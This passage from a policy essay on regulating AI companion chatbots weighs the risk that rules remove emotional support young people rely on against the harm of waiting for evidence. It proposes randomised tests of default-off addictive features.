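Rules could also take away support that people need. In a survey of 1,160 British people aged 18 to 24, Muldoon and Mullally found that two in five had used an AI companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support. The Bennett School article cites figures showing that 16,522 people in England's health service had waited more than 18 months for mental health treatment. Without a chatbot, someone on that list may have no support. But the wellbeing app Flourish shows that support doesn't have to come with pressure to stay.

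The last objection is that lawmakers are writing rules before anyone knows what works. The memory rule for minors and the three-hour reminder both support this objection. But waiting also does harm, especially to children, and the companies that hold the most useful data have little reason to hurry. Governments could learn more by testing measures as they introduce them. For example, the Commission could have asked companies to turn off addictive features by default for a randomly chosen group of users, and then counted how many turned them back on.
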